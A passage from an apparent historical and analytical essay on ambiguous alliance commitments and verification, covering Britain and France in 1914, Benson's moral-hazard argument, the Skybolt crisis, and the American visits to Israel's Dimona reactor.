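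At breakfast on Sunday 2 August, Lichnowsky, the German ambassador, tearfully begged Asquith not to side with France. Asquith replied that Britain had no desire to intervene, and that Germany could make intervention impossible by staying out of Belgium and not sending its fleet into the Channel against the French coast. The cabinet then met for nearly three hours and came close to splitting, according to *Asquith’s notes, 2 August 1914*. Ministers agreed "with some difficulty" on a naval assurance, which Grey gave to Cambon that afternoon. If the German fleet came into the Channel or through the North Sea to attack French coasts or shipping, the British fleet would give all the protection in its power, provided Parliament approved. This was the first time in the crisis that Britain had promised more than diplomatic support.

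On Monday 3 August, Grey read the 1912 letter to the Commons and told members that they remained perfectly free to decide. Shortly before, he had heard that Germany would not attack the northern French coast if Britain pledged neutrality, an offer he called far too narrow. German leaders apparently still thought they could keep Britain neutral by offering concessions. This was reasonable given what they had seen, since the cabinet had made no commitment until 2 August. German troops invaded Belgium on 4 August, and Britain declared war.

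### What joint planning could and could not show

The staff talks were weak evidence of British intentions, though they looked like good evidence because both governments could observe them. A Britain determined to fight would have held the talks, and so would a Britain that had not made up its mind, which was the argument the French had used for them in 1906. Under Bayes' rule, seeing an action that both kinds of partner are about equally likely to take should hardly change an estimate of which kind one has. The plans showed that Britain could send an army, but not whether a cabinet would order it to go.

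France nevertheless came to depend on the generous reading of Britain's commitment. Grey told the Commons that the French fleet was in the Mediterranean because of the confidence and friendship between the two countries. This left France's northern and western coasts exposed, and Grey thought France was entitled to know at once whether it could count on British support there. Britain also had a selfish reason to help, because if ministers said nothing, France might bring its fleet home and leave British trade routes in the Mediterranean at risk. The arrangement therefore partly created the obligation that the letter had disclaimed, though only at sea.

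Because the talks were secret, they raised French expectations without doing much to deter Germany. Joint planning may deter more when it is part of a formal alliance. Rice University's *Allies’ military strength, foreign-policy positions important for deterring potential challengers* (2015) summarises a study by Leeds and her co-authors of disputes from 1816 to 2000. States in alliances with a high level of peacetime military coordination were 23% less likely to become targets than states whose alliances required little. However, those states also had an alliance pledge, which Britain had not given France.

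Better verification would not have told Cambon, the French ambassador, whether Britain would fight, because Britain had not yet decided, as Grey truthfully told him. A French observer with full access to Whitehall on 1 August 1914 would have found a general working through war scenarios, a prime minister denying that he had promised an army, and a cabinet close to breaking up.

### Whether a clear pledge would have kept the peace

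Many historians think Grey should have been clearer about what Britain would do. *Constructing International Security* (Benson, 2012) cites Albertini, Snyder and Trachtenberg for the charge that his vagueness failed to prevent an avoidable escalation and may have led both camps to act on misperceptions of British intentions. Grey heard a similar argument at the time. Sir Francis Bertie, the British ambassador in Paris, wrote to him on 30 July 1914 that people there felt Germany would not fight if Britain declared its solidarity with France and Russia, because the British fleet could cut off German supplies by sea.

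The last days before the war offer a small test of this view. On 2 August, Asquith gave Lichnowsky two definite conditions, one naval and one concerning Belgium. By the next day Germany was offering to meet the naval condition in return for British neutrality, and a day later it violated the Belgian one. The timing does not prove that the offer was a response to the warning. Still, German leaders seem to have been willing to heed a clear British condition when it required little sacrifice, but not when it upset their plan of campaign. A warning given before the armies began to mobilise might have done more.

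Defenders of the vague policy reply that a firm promise would have emboldened France and Russia. During the Bosnian crisis of 1908, Grey told the Russian minister, Izvolsky, that British public opinion would not justify promising more than diplomatic support in a Balkan affair, and by Grey's account Russia never asked for more. The evidence from 1914 fits this argument less well. Bertie complained in the same letter that the French were looking to Britain to act instead of pressing the Russian government to moderate its zeal. So vagueness had not made the French very cautious, although a firm pledge would presumably have given them even less reason to restrain Russia.

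The stronger defence is that ministers who nearly split over guarding the Channel would not have approved a promise to send an army, and Grey might have brought down the government if he had made one on his own. Benson therefore warns against treating 1914 as a case of deliberate ambiguity. Grey's weak signals could have come from the conflicting pressures of an emergency abroad and a public at home set on neutrality. If so, the outbreak of war is poor evidence against ambiguity that a government chooses in order to influence both its ally and its opponent.

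### Benson's moral-hazard argument

Benson's explanation of why governments choose ambiguity starts from *moral hazard*, the tendency to take more risks when someone else bears part of the harm. An ally with a firm promise of help may provoke its opponent in the hope of winning concessions. This is the risk behind the fear of entrapment, and Benson asks how a treaty can reduce it and still deter an attacker.

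A state could promise only limited help, but Benson thinks such a limit is often not credible, because a powerful state that has entered a war has strong incentives to win it. A state could also promise help only if the opponent starts the fighting, which works when the defender can tell who started it. The Eisenhower administration could not count on knowing this in 1954, when China was shelling the island of Quemoy. Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists held small islands just off the Chinese mainland, and skirmishes were both launched from these islands and aimed at them. Hostilities there would have been hard to monitor, so Chiang might have provoked a war and blamed the Communists.

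The United States promised by treaty to defend Taiwan and the Pescadores, plus "such other territories as may be determined by mutual agreement". Secretary of State Dulles called the policy "deterrence by uncertainty". In Benson's terms, this is a *probabilistic commitment*, a credible promise that the defender may intervene. Many treaties create one by leaving the final decision to a body such as a legislature, whose vote nobody can predict when the allies sign.

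A made-up example shows how one uncertain promise can restrain two states. Let *p* be the probability that the defender intervenes. The opponent gains 10 by attacking if the defender stays out and loses 30 if it intervenes. The ally gains 10 by provoking a war if the defender intervenes and loses 20 if it stays out. Their expected gains are

Opponent: 10(1 − *p*) − 30*p* = 10 − 40*p*

Ally: 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*) = 30*p* − 20

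The opponent holds back if *p* is above 1/4, and the ally holds back if *p* is below 2/3. Any probability in between restrains both, whereas a promise certain to be kept would restrain only the opponent. But if the opponent expects to win before much help arrives, and so would lose only 5 when the defender intervenes, it holds back only if *p* is above 2/3, and no promise can restrain both.

Schelling objected to the Quemoy policy on the grounds that any visible loophole weakens a threat. Benson replies that Schelling ignored the ally's behaviour. A further difficulty, which 1914 illustrates better than Quemoy, is that the ally and the opponent each act on their own estimate of *p*, the probability that the defender will intervene. A true value of 0.5 would restrain both if they knew it. But if the ally believes *p* is 0.8 and the opponent believes it is 0.2, the ally expects to gain 4 from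 a war and the opponent expects to gain 2, so neither holds back. Benson assumes a single public promise, but in 1914 France had seen secret British war plans, which probably pushed French and German estimates further apart.

Benson's argument also suggests that governments use ambiguity partly as a substitute for monitoring. A defender that could reliably see who fired first could make its promise conditional on that. *Explaining Ambiguity in Alliance*, a master's thesis at Duke University (Zhang 2026), similarly reports that patrons tend to write more ambiguous commitments when they are less able to screen their clients or face greater gaps in information.

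### Which promises go with war

Benson classified the 259 alliances that states formed between 1816 and 2000 to deter threats to allies. He classed 74 as unconditional, 139 as conditional on someone outside the alliance starting the conflict, and 46 as ambiguous. His *Unpacking Alliances* (2011) uses a slightly different classification to test which kinds of promise are associated with conflict. It also includes *compellent* alliances, which aim to force a change on someone else.

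| Kind of promise | What the allies promise | Number | Likelihood of a dispute, compared with no alliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unconditional compellent | Support in any war, as in the German–Italian Pact of Steel (1939) | 33 | 249% higher |
| Conditional compellent | Force if a target rejects a stated demand | 19 | No clear difference |
| Unconditional deterrent | Defence, even by striking first, as in the British–Polish pact (1939) | 64 | 25% higher |
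| Conditional deterrent | Help if an opponent attacks | 139 | 18% lower |
| Probabilistic deterrent | Possible help, as in the US treaty with Taiwan (1954) | 64 | No clear difference |

The compellent rows count disputes that an alliance member starts, and the deterrent rows count disputes that someone else starts with a member. The 18% reduction is small in absolute terms, from 0.63% to 0.52% a year for a given pair of states.

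These results give little support to either side of the argument over 1914. Conditional promises from a major power to a minor one were the only kind associated with fewer violent attacks, with a likelihood 39% lower. France was a major power, and Benson found no such reduction for promises to major powers. Ambiguous promises were associated with neither more nor fewer attacks overall. But the figures do not show whether those promises restrained the allies who received them, which is the other half of Benson's argument. Governments may also choose ambiguity when relations are already tense, and Benson acknowledges that such selection could distort the comparison.

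### How often allies keep their word

*Do alliances work?*, published in The Strategist, reports that Alan Ned Sabrosky concluded in the 1980s that allies had fought alongside each other in only 27% of wars, sat out 61% and fought each other in 12%. Sabrosky had not checked whether each treaty covered the war. Many treaties apply only to particular opponents or regions, and many do not require the allies to fight. *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (Leeds, Long and Mitchell, 2000) took the specific obligations into account and found that alliances were reliable 74.5% of the time.

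In 1914, for example, Italy belonged to the Triple Alliance with Germany and Austria-Hungary but stayed neutral. Sabrosky's measure would count it as an ally that did not help its partners. As Grey understood it, Italy believed it had no obligation to fight because the alliance was defensive and the war was aggressive.

The 74.5% figure is not settled. *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (2018), which extends the data to 2003, puts compliance at 50%, with a sharp difference between earlier and later periods. Even so, much of what looked like betrayal in Sabrosky's count came from reading "alliance" as a promise to join any war, a mistake partners can also make. Cambon's case was harder because he had read the text and probably agreed with Grey about what it meant. Britain could have discussed the crisis with France, declined to fight and kept its written word, even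 though arrangements outside the letter had left the French coast exposed.

### The case for constructive ambiguity

Despite the outcome in 1914, a government can have good reasons to leave a promise vague. No treaty can list every incident in advance, and a firm pledge may alarm an opponent into arming or finding allies of its own. Ministers who would resign over a precise text may accept a looser one. The 1912 letter gave the French a written right to be consulted in a crisis, and it let the British cabinet keep the partnership without forming an alliance, which it could not have agreed to. Both governments knew that the letter left open whether Britain would fight.

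An ambiguous commitment becomes unfair when one partner starts to rely on the stronger reading and the other lets it. On 2 August 1914, British ministers found an alternative to both full alliance and silence. They could promise to protect one stretch of French coast against one visible act, and leave open whether to send an army. Cambon had told Grey in 1912 that France might need to know whether it could depend on armed help. By the time France received this limited answer, Germany was already at war with Russia.

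## The Skybolt missile crisis between Britain and the United States, 1960–1962

By 1962 Britain was relying on an American promise. Its government had planned the future of its nuclear force around Skybolt, a missile that the United States was developing. In November of that year the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, decided to cancel it. The quarrel was bad enough for President Kennedy to ask Richard Neustadt, a political scientist who advised him, to investigate. *Report to JFK* (Neustadt, 1999), his study, which stayed secret for thirty years, explains how two governments on excellent terms surprised each other so badly.

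The British were better placed than Cambon had been in 1914. They had a written offer, a right to information about the missile and easy access to senior officials in Washington.

### Why Britain depended on Skybolt

Skybolt was a ballistic missile that bombers would launch in flight from beyond the reach of Soviet air defences. The US Air Force issued its requirements in January 1959, according to the President's Science Advisory Committee's *The Skybolt Air-Launched Ballistic Missile Program* (1960). The missile had to have a range of 1,000 nautical miles, fit both American bombers and Britain's V-bombers, and enter service by 1963. A Defense Department committee soon concluded that developers could not meet these requirements on schedule.

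Britain had spent about £60 million building its own land-based missile, Blue Streak. Prime Minister Macmillan later told Kennedy that the launch sites would have been near towns, in view of observers and protesters, and that he had been ready to drop the missile if he could get anything else. Skybolt was attractive because it would prolong the life of Britain's existing bombers and looked cheap. Time's *The Scrap Over Skybolt* reported that Britain would pay only the production costs of the missiles it ordered, though it had also spent $25 million adapting its Vulcan bombers. Macmillan cancelled Blue Streak in 1960.

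The two countries needed the missile for different jobs. *GAM-87A Skybolt Revised Program* (1961), a memorandum to the US Secretary of the Air Force, described Skybolt as mainly useful for attacking air defences and a poor choice for retaliating against cities, because the bombers carrying it might not survive long enough to launch it. But Britain's deterrent rested on the threat of retaliation. The United States had other missiles for that purpose, including the submarine-launched Polaris, so it could give up Skybolt without losing its deterrent.

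### What Eisenhower and Macmillan agreed

Before Macmillan visited Eisenhower in March 1960, Herter reported in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Herter to President Eisenhower* an impression that the British might withhold port facilities in Scotland for American Polaris submarines until they got satisfaction on missiles. He recommended relating the British assurance on ports to the American assurance on Skybolt.

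Eisenhower and Macmillan discussed the matter alone on 28 March, at Eisenhower's farm in Gettysburg, and nobody kept a record. At about ten that evening the British handed over a draft summary of the agreement. According to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Files*, it did not match what American officials understood the president to have intended. The next morning the officials gave the British ambassador their own version, and he came back with a lightly revised draft that still missed the distinctions in theirs. They went through the shortcomings with him, and by half past one Macmillan had initialled a text that satisfied them. Lansdowne and Cambon had taken a week to notice a similar gap between their accounts.

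Eisenhower worded the American offer carefully. In *Memorandum From President Eisenhower to Prime Minister Macmillan*, he offered to sell Britain Skybolt missiles without warheads from 1965, with no unusual conditions on their use. The offer was "necessarily dependent on the successful and timely completion of its development program". He declined to discuss a separate deal on Polaris while NATO was considering a wider missile programme. In a final paragraph, he welcomed British willingness in principle to make Scottish ports available "in the same spirit of cooperation". The memorandum did not make the sale conditional on access to the ports.

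The two defence ministers, Gates and Watkinson, then also agreed that the United States would make "every reasonable effort" to complete Skybolt, and that Britain would have full access to the necessary information and could send scientists to work with the developers. If the missile succeeded and fitted the V-bombers, Britain intended to order about a hundred. The two governments signed a detailed agreement on 27 September 1960.

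At Nassau in December 1962, Macmillan told Kennedy that he was relying on a gentlemen's understanding rather than on the terms of the agreement, and that Eisenhower had wanted the submarine base at Holy Loch in return. Herter's advice shows that Macmillan had good grounds for remembering a bargain, but his memory was less reliable on the details. He told Kennedy that the British had accepted Holy Loch as more remote than the site they preferred, and harder for Bertrand Russell's anti-nuclear protesters to reach. Yet notes to Macmillan's *Letter From Prime Minister Macmillan to President Eisenhower* record that in June 1960 he had objected to the Clyde, the estuary on which Holy Loch lies, because it was so close to Glasgow. Because the understanding was unwritten, nobody had a text they could use to correct such a slip.

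The written terms covered the possibility that the missile would fail. They were much less clear about a missile that engineers could probably finish but that the United States no longer needed. Whether stopping work in that case would breach a promise of "every reasonable effort" depended on whether reasonableness was judged by British or American needs. Britain had deliberately kept its promise to France before 1914 vague, but the drafters of the Skybolt terms seem not to have considered this case.

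### Five weeks of waiting

Hansard (1962), the record of parliamentary debates, gives the British version of the warning. Peter Thorneycroft, by then defence minister, told the Commons that on a visit to the United States in September he learned of concern about rising costs, but was also assured that American plans assumed delivery of Skybolt. At the beginning of November, McNamara told him that the missile's future was under review and promised to take no decision without the fullest consultation.

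For the next five weeks each man waited for the other. In Neustadt's reconstruction, McNamara thought he had given the British time to work out what they wanted instead, and expected them to ask for it. Thorneycroft thought the government withdrawing the missile would offer a replacement, and hoped for Polaris. Hearing nothing, McNamara could suppose that the British were studying their options, and Thorneycroft could suppose that the Americans were preparing an offer or had not decided. British ministers also had a reason to keep quiet, because a leak that they were seeking a substitute would have helped kill a missile they were still defending in Parliament.

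According to the White House's *Last conversation with the President before NATO meeting of December 1962* (1962), McNamara told Kennedy on 10 December that he would give the British three choices. They could pay the remaining development costs of Skybolt themselves, take an adapted version of Hound Dog (an older American air-launched missile), or join some kind of multilateral force. He did not plan to open with Polaris, but thought that Washington might offer it "at some stage", on condition that the British force became part of a multilateral one when such a force existed.

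At the same meeting, some of Kennedy's advisers showed how little they understood Britain's dependence on the missile. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, suspected that the British might never have bought Skybolt anyway, and McNamara largely agreed. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, was more worried and wanted a major effort to help the British with the development costs, so that they would have a fair chance of getting what they had counted on. Kennedy sided with McNamara and said he was not eager to pay a large share of the cost of a weapon for the British alone.

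McNamara met Thorneycroft in London the next day. The Press (1962), a New Zealand newspaper, relayed a *Daily Mail* account of "a grim dogfight", after which McNamara was believed to have telephoned Kennedy, shocked and surprised by the British stand. This is hearsay, but it fits the White House record, which shows that McNamara had expected the British to be displeased "at least at first". He had apparently expected them to negotiate rather than air a grievance.

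The press and Parliament made the crisis worse. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, had said in a speech on 5 December that Britain's attempt to play a separate power role was "about played out" (quoted in The National Interest's *The Pressures of Nuclear War Almost Broke the U.S.-UK Alliance*). One Conservative MP told Thorneycroft that the British people were tired of being pushed around.

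### The settlement at Nassau

Kennedy and Macmillan met in the Bahamas from 18 to 21 December. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1962) records that on 19 December Kennedy accepted that some people would see the cancellation as an attempt to end Britain's deterrent. To counter this, he offered to split the remaining development cost of about $200 million. This went further than anything Thorneycroft had heard in London. Kennedy argued that Britain would get the benefit of about $450 million of American work for $100 million.

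Rusk's similar idea might have prevented the quarrel nine days earlier, but by Nassau it was too late, partly because the Americans had publicly criticized the missile. Thorneycroft complained that Parliament now knew Skybolt to be late, expensive and unreliable. McNamara said that Skybolt would be an effective deterrent but put its operational reliability at only 20% to 30%. Macmillan wanted Polaris, and compared the change to switching from a lame horse to one that could run. Kennedy replied that these were two different races. Polaris would last much longer than any bomber force, and he expected trouble with de Gaulle and, later, with the Germans if he gave it to Britain and refused France.

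The next day Macmillan conceded that Polaris was more than a substitute for Skybolt and that it opened a new phase in British-American relations. The leaders then agreed on terms, later restated in a letter of 6 April 1963 in Hansard (1963). The United States would supply Polaris missiles without warheads, Britain would build the submarines, and both would use their "best endeavours" to develop a multilateral NATO nuclear force. Britain would assign its submarines to NATO but could withdraw them when it judged that supreme national interests were at stake.

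The Nassau bargain was fairly clear about missiles but ambiguous about control. George Ball, the American under-secretary of state, told the British there that Washington's idea of a multinational force meant crews of mixed nationality and no right of withdrawal. Macmillan meant national forces working together under the governments that contributed them, and he doubted that Germany would be satisfied with providing one sailor in fifteen. Both governments knew they disagreed, so the phrase "best endeavours" was constructive ambiguity. NATO never created the mixed-crew force, and Britain got its submarines.

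Macmillan misjudged, or at least understated, how de Gaulle would react. He told Kennedy that a new agreement would have "absolutely none" of the feared effect on Britain's negotiations to join the Common Market. De Gaulle vetoed British entry on 14 January 1963 and spoke about Nassau at the same press conference. He may well have already decided on the veto and used the missile deal to justify it.

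### Neustadt's diagnosis

According to the library summary of Neustadt's report, the crisis grew out of "a massive misunderstanding". Macmillan had been acting on the assumption that Washington would complete Skybolt and sell it to him. Neustadt attributes the misunderstanding mostly to each side's preoccupation with problems at home. McNamara was trying to cut Skybolt from his budget against the wishes of his own air force, and he saw Britain as a secondary complication. Macmillan and Thorneycroft had to protect a weak government whose claim to an independent deterrent now depended on the missile. Because the two sides knew each other well, each assumed it understood the other's position and didn't check.

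In *Alliance Politics* (1970), Neustadt compared Skybolt with the Suez crisis of 1956 and found the same sequence in both. The allies misread each other and held back from speaking frankly. Each was then surprised by what the other did, took it for bad faith and retaliated. Friendship made this worse because it raised expectations. A British minister would have questioned a Soviet assurance closely, but he expected an American colleague to understand his difficulty without being told.

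This fits Jervis's view that people with nothing to hide assume that others perceive them accurately. It also fits Macmillan's explanation to Kennedy that he had discounted the warnings about Skybolt because he took them for rumours spread by rival firms or services, as happened in England. He was interpreting the American government by what he knew of his own, and he might have been right if there had been no Polaris.

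Some analysts suspect that the British deliberately waited to ask for Polaris. A minister who asked in November would have done so as a customer, whereas Macmillan could ask at Nassau as an injured ally, and he came away with a better missile. The result is consistent with that suspicion. But waiting was risky because Kennedy might have held to his terms, and Macmillan told Kennedy that he himself was "terribly to blame" for not having continued with a British missile. Neustadt's account assumes less foresight by everyone involved.

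### Whether Washington wanted to end the British deterrent

Many British politicians were confident at the time that Washington disliked Britain's independent nuclear force, used a few test failures as a pretext to end it, and was surprised only by the resistance.

There was evidence for this. McNamara had condemned separate national nuclear forces within NATO in a speech at Ann Arbor on 16 June 1962, which Jones (2019) examines in *Prelude to the Skybolt Crisis*. He said soon afterwards that he had not meant Britain's force, but this could reassure only someone who already trusted him. The plan to withhold Polaris until the British accepted a multilateral condition also looks like pressure. At Nassau, Kennedy said he would consider a Polaris arrangement if it moved Europe away from national deterrents.

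The American offers count against the theory that the United States cancelled Skybolt to end Britain's nuclear force. Hound Dog and a British-financed Skybolt would both have left Britain with its own force, though neither was very appealing. A government trying to end that force would hardly have offered $100 million to extend its life, and then a missile that could outlast the bombers by decades. The United States also had adequate reasons of its own to cancel. McNamara called Skybolt the most complex system the country had attempted and said its record of failure was worse than normal, while Polaris was doing well. Kennedy said he would have gone ahead with Skybolt if he had lacked other systems.

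*The Skybolt Missile Cancellation* (1995), a Virginia Tech thesis, takes a position between the two sides. It rejects the official explanation that the decision was purely technical and financial, and attributes the cancellation mainly to changes in Kennedy's military policy and a stronger interest in disarmament. This is compatible with Neustadt's account of the crisis, because such policy changes could damage Britain without being aimed at it.

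The British were probably wrong about why McNamara cancelled Skybolt, but partly right about why nobody hurried to offer them Polaris. Several officials in Washington would have been happy to see national deterrents disappear. They did not control the decision, but their preferences helped delay an offer of Polaris until Nassau. Someone in London who assumed that the US government acted as a unified whole, the habit Jervis warned about, could easily have taken these officials' views and McNamara's budget decision as parts of a plot against Britain's deterrent.

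### What British officials knew, and what they needed to know

The crisis did not stem from a lack of information about the missile. Thorneycroft told the Commons that the government had known from the outset that Skybolt was a formidable development problem, and had since learned of various difficulties. By December 1962 all five flight tests had failed, three in the first stage and two in the second. Jo Grimond, the Liberal leader, pointed out that a congressional committee had been criticising Skybolt for two and a half years, and that the Americans had stopped building the B-52, the bomber meant to carry it, nine months earlier.

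| When | What London knew about the missile | What Washington had told it about American intentions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spring 1960 | It was at an early stage of development | The United States would sell it if development succeeded |
| September 1962 | Costs were rising and causing concern | Plans assumed delivery |
| Early November 1962 | Much the same | The future of the missile was under review, with consultation to come |
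| 11 December 1962 | It would be late, expensive and perhaps unreliable | Washington wanted to stop; its terms for a replacement were unclear |

The September entry is Thorneycroft's version. A December 1962 newspaper report, preserved in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, quoted unnamed sources as saying that he had heard the doubts "perfectly clear" in September. Both accounts could be true. An official can say both that a programme is in trouble and that it remains in the plan, and a minister whose policy depends on it will remember the second remark.

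The failures said little about what Washington would do. Another MP claimed that Polaris had failed 13 times in a row at the same stage, and the Americans had kept it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that British officials began 90% confident that Washington would keep Skybolt, and that a run of five failures happens to 20% of the missiles it keeps and 30% of those it cancels. The failures should lower their confidence only to

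(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.3) = 0.18 / 0.21 = 0.86.

Suppose the British had learned instead that McNamara was leaving new money for Skybolt out of his next budget, and that this happens to 2% of missile programs that survive and 90% of those that don't. Their confidence that Skybolt would survive would have fallen to 0.018 / 0.108, or 0.17. The 1960 agreement gave British scientists full access to the project, where they could learn about motors and guidance, but no access to the Pentagon budget review, where McNamara was comparing Skybolt with missiles that worked.

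The day after the Nassau conference ended, the US Air Force fired a sixth Skybolt and reported a success. The programme stayed cancelled.

A British observer in McNamara's office would have given London earlier notice of the cancellation, but could not have reported what Britain would get instead, because Washington, like Grey's cabinet in 1914, had not yet decided. On 10 December McNamara was still thinking aloud about Polaris. A blunt question in November, "if you cancel, will you sell us Polaris, and on what conditions?", might have done more than any inspection by forcing Washington to decide sooner.

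### The Nuclear Planning Group

A related problem was that several European allies wanted a say in nuclear matters. The American answer was a jointly manned force. At Nassau, Lord Home, the British foreign secretary, thought the Europeans would be satisfied with an American, British and French force if they knew about its deployment and targeting. Thorneycroft proposed letting them in "at the shallow end of the pool" by giving them this kind of information, but Ball said that it would not work.

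NATO eventually did something similar. In 1965, with the mixed-crew force stalled, McNamara proposed that a small group of defence ministers study nuclear consultation, and in December 1966 the alliance set up the Nuclear Planning Group. The United States, Britain, West Germany and Italy had permanent seats, other members took turns, and France stayed out. Ministers met regularly, officials prepared the work between meetings, and the Americans briefed the ministers on weapons and plans that Washington had previously kept largely to itself. The allies also drafted policy together, and by the end of 1969 they had agreed provisional guidelines on the first use of tactical nuclear weapons.

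A standing group of this kind makes awkward questions routine. A minister can raise doubts at a scheduled meeting as part of the job, whereas Thorneycroft would have had to make a special approach and reveal his anxiety. Drafting guidelines together also exposes differences of interpretation before a crisis.

The evidence that the planning group reduced mistrust is circumstantial. European pressure for shared ownership of nuclear weapons faded after 1966, and West Germany gave up any claim to its own when it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in November 1969. One would expect both developments if consultation had reassured the Germans. But the mixed-crew force had been losing support before the group existed, relations with the Soviet Union were improving, and the West German government that signed the treaty had only just taken office. There is no comparable alliance without a planning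 group, so it is hard to say how much this one contributed to the change.

Later disputes show the limits of such consultation. In the late 1970s the allies discussed the neutron bomb at length, and Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, took political risks at home to prepare for its deployment. In April 1978 President Carter deferred production. Schmidt was well informed about the weapon, but he was furious because he had counted on a decision that Carter had not finally made.

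## Israel's nuclear assurance to the United States and the Dimona visits, 1961–1970

In the 1960s Israel repeatedly promised the United States, including in writing, that it would not be the first country to introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East. American scientists visited Israel's reactor at Dimona, in the Negev desert, about once a year. Israel nevertheless assembled its first nuclear devices in 1967, about a month after a visiting American team had reported that Dimona had no plant for extracting the plutonium these devices required.

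Israel was a friend of the United States but had no formal American security guarantee, which weakened Washington's position from the start. Cohen and Burr ask in *Israel crosses the threshold* (2006) how the United States could deny Israel the ultimate defence if it would not guarantee Israel's borders. Their account rests largely on declassified American documents. Israel's side is harder to document because Israel still neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons.

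### The reactor and its cover story

Israel secretly began building at Dimona in 1958, with French help. American diplomats first heard of the project in the summer of 1960 from an American company official, according to the National Security Archive (2015), which publishes declassified documents. On 2 December, a US intelligence committee reported that the project included a plant for separating plutonium from the reactor's used fuel, which pointed to weapons. Burr and Cohen (2024), in *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*, call this the only known American intelligence report to describe the project correctly and without qualification.

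The CIA was more cautious in its estimate six days later. It thought plutonium for weapons was "at least one major purpose" of the site but did not rule out research or electricity. Burr and Cohen explain in Al Majalla's *How Israel deceived the US and built the bomb* that from 1961 until at least 1967, American analysts assumed Israel had not yet decided whether to build a separation plant. Perhaps the committee's finding was lost because so few people saw its report.

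On 22 December 1960 Prime Minister Ben-Gurion told the Israeli parliament that Dimona was a research reactor that would serve industry, agriculture, health and science. Dimona's director gave the first American visitors a similar account in May 1961.

### Guests at Dimona

A second team came in 1962, and History News Network's *Concerned About Nuclear Weapons Potential, John F. Kennedy Pushed for Inspection* describes both early tours as "stage-managed". From April 1963 President Kennedy demanded two inspections a year, which Ben-Gurion and his successor, Levi Eshkol, tried to avoid. Letters published by the National Security Archive show that Kennedy then warned that American support for Israel could be "seriously jeopardized" if Washington could not get reliable information about the reactor.

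Israel accepted regular visits, but they took place only about once a year, and accounts differ on whether there were eight or nine by 1969. In a conversation with Secretary of State Dean Rusk in February 1966, a year after the previous visit, the Israeli foreign minister was still promising to lobby at home for the next one. According to the American record in Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*, Rusk also objected that private assurances were of limited value.

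The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear work, supplied the scientists, who usually spent one day at the site. Before they arrived, Dimona's staff spent weeks making the story that Dimona was for research believable. They disguised parts of the site and concealed an underground separation plant, which no visiting team ever found. According to Jewish Virtual Library, Eshkol told colleagues he was afraid the Americans would find the plant and expose him as a liar.

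| Visit | What the team reported | What Israel had done, as historians now believe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1965 | No near-term possibility of a weapons programme | Completed the separation plant |
| 1966 | No evidence of weapons work, but a "bare possibility" of about 3 kg of plutonium since the last visit | Started producing weapons-grade plutonium |
| April 1967 | No separation plant, either finished or under construction | Assembled two or three devices about a month later |

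The scientists who visited in 1965 judged that the reactor could produce plutonium very well and recommended visits at least once a year. The teams thought that Israel could install a separation plant within 12 to 18 months, so an annual visit would presumably catch the work in progress. That reasoning failed if Israel already had a plant. In 1966 the AEC considered that Israel might be hiding one, and recommended that American intelligence keep the whole country under constant surveillance.

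Better information arrived shortly before the 1967 visit. On 9 March Thomas Hughes, the head of the State Department's intelligence bureau, passed on reports from sources in Tel Aviv that Israel had completed, or was about to complete, a separation plant at Dimona and could assemble weapons in six to eight weeks. Hughes doubted the timing but wanted the next team to investigate. Historians do not know whether the team saw his memorandum. In its preliminary report, the team flatly denied that the plant existed.

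### How much a guided tour can show

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst in 1964 thought there was an even chance that Israel had a weapons programme. Inspectors who could go anywhere would miss such a programme 20% of the time, while guests on a prepared tour would miss it 95% of the time. If neither group ever raises a false alarm and each visit is independent, the probability of a programme after three clean reports is

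Free inspection: 0.2³ / (0.2³ + 1) = 0.008

Guided tour: 0.95³ / (0.95³ + 1) = 0.46

An analyst who mistook the tours for unrestricted inspections would be more than 99% sure that Israel had no programme, even though the tours should hardly have changed the original estimate. Treating the visits as independent evidence makes the error worse, because a host who has hidden a plant once can probably do it again.

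A State Department paper prepared for Eshkol's visit to President Johnson in January 1968 said that officials were "reasonably, though not entirely, confident" that Israel had not started a weapons programme. They based this on "our irregular visits", as quoted in the National Security Archive's *The Battle over the NPT*. Israel had assembled its first devices more than six months earlier.

The error had other causes besides the visits, since the CIA was already hedging in December 1960, before any team had seen the site. The visits also left some people unconvinced. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, told American diplomats in January 1965 that he believed Israel had already started building nuclear weapons, as Cohen and Burr recount in *How Israel Built a Nuclear Program Right Under the Americans’ Noses* (2021). Some CIA officials had concluded by 1966 that Israel had a full weapons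 capability, but the agency apparently did not tell the State Department. The clean reports seem to have been most misleading to officials who had little other information.

Israel and the United States both restricted the visits. After the last one, in July 1969, the American team complained that the Israelis had prevented a "full examination". The National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006) reports that the team's members also thought their own government would not support a real inspection in which they felt authorised to ask pertinent questions. The American ambassador asked for another visit but did not get one.

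That same month Yitzhak Rabin, Israel's ambassador in Washington, told American officials that the visits gave them "a close look at what Israel is doing in the nuclear field". He said that no other American ally had such an arrangement and that everything seemed to be working as agreed. Elliot Richardson, the under-secretary of state, replied that the visits did not remove American concerns. Rabin's remark shows how a restricted check can help the inspected party, which can cite the visits without mentioning what the inspectors could not see.

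### Warnke, Rabin and the word "introduce"

Israel put its assurance in writing in a 1965 memorandum of understanding, but nobody had settled whether a country introduced a weapon by building, deploying, testing or announcing it. Rusk seems to have noticed that Israel was keeping its options open. In July 1966 he told Israeli diplomats that the nuclear card was either in their deck or it was not, and that if it was not, they should accept international safeguards. According to the Jewish Virtual Library text of the record, he added that if Israel was holding the option open, it should forget American support.

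The disagreement came into the open in November 1968, when Paul Warnke, an assistant secretary of defence, negotiated with Rabin over Israel's request to buy 50 F-4 Phantom aircraft. Countries had begun signing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them. American officials saw the sale as their last good chance to get Israel to sign.

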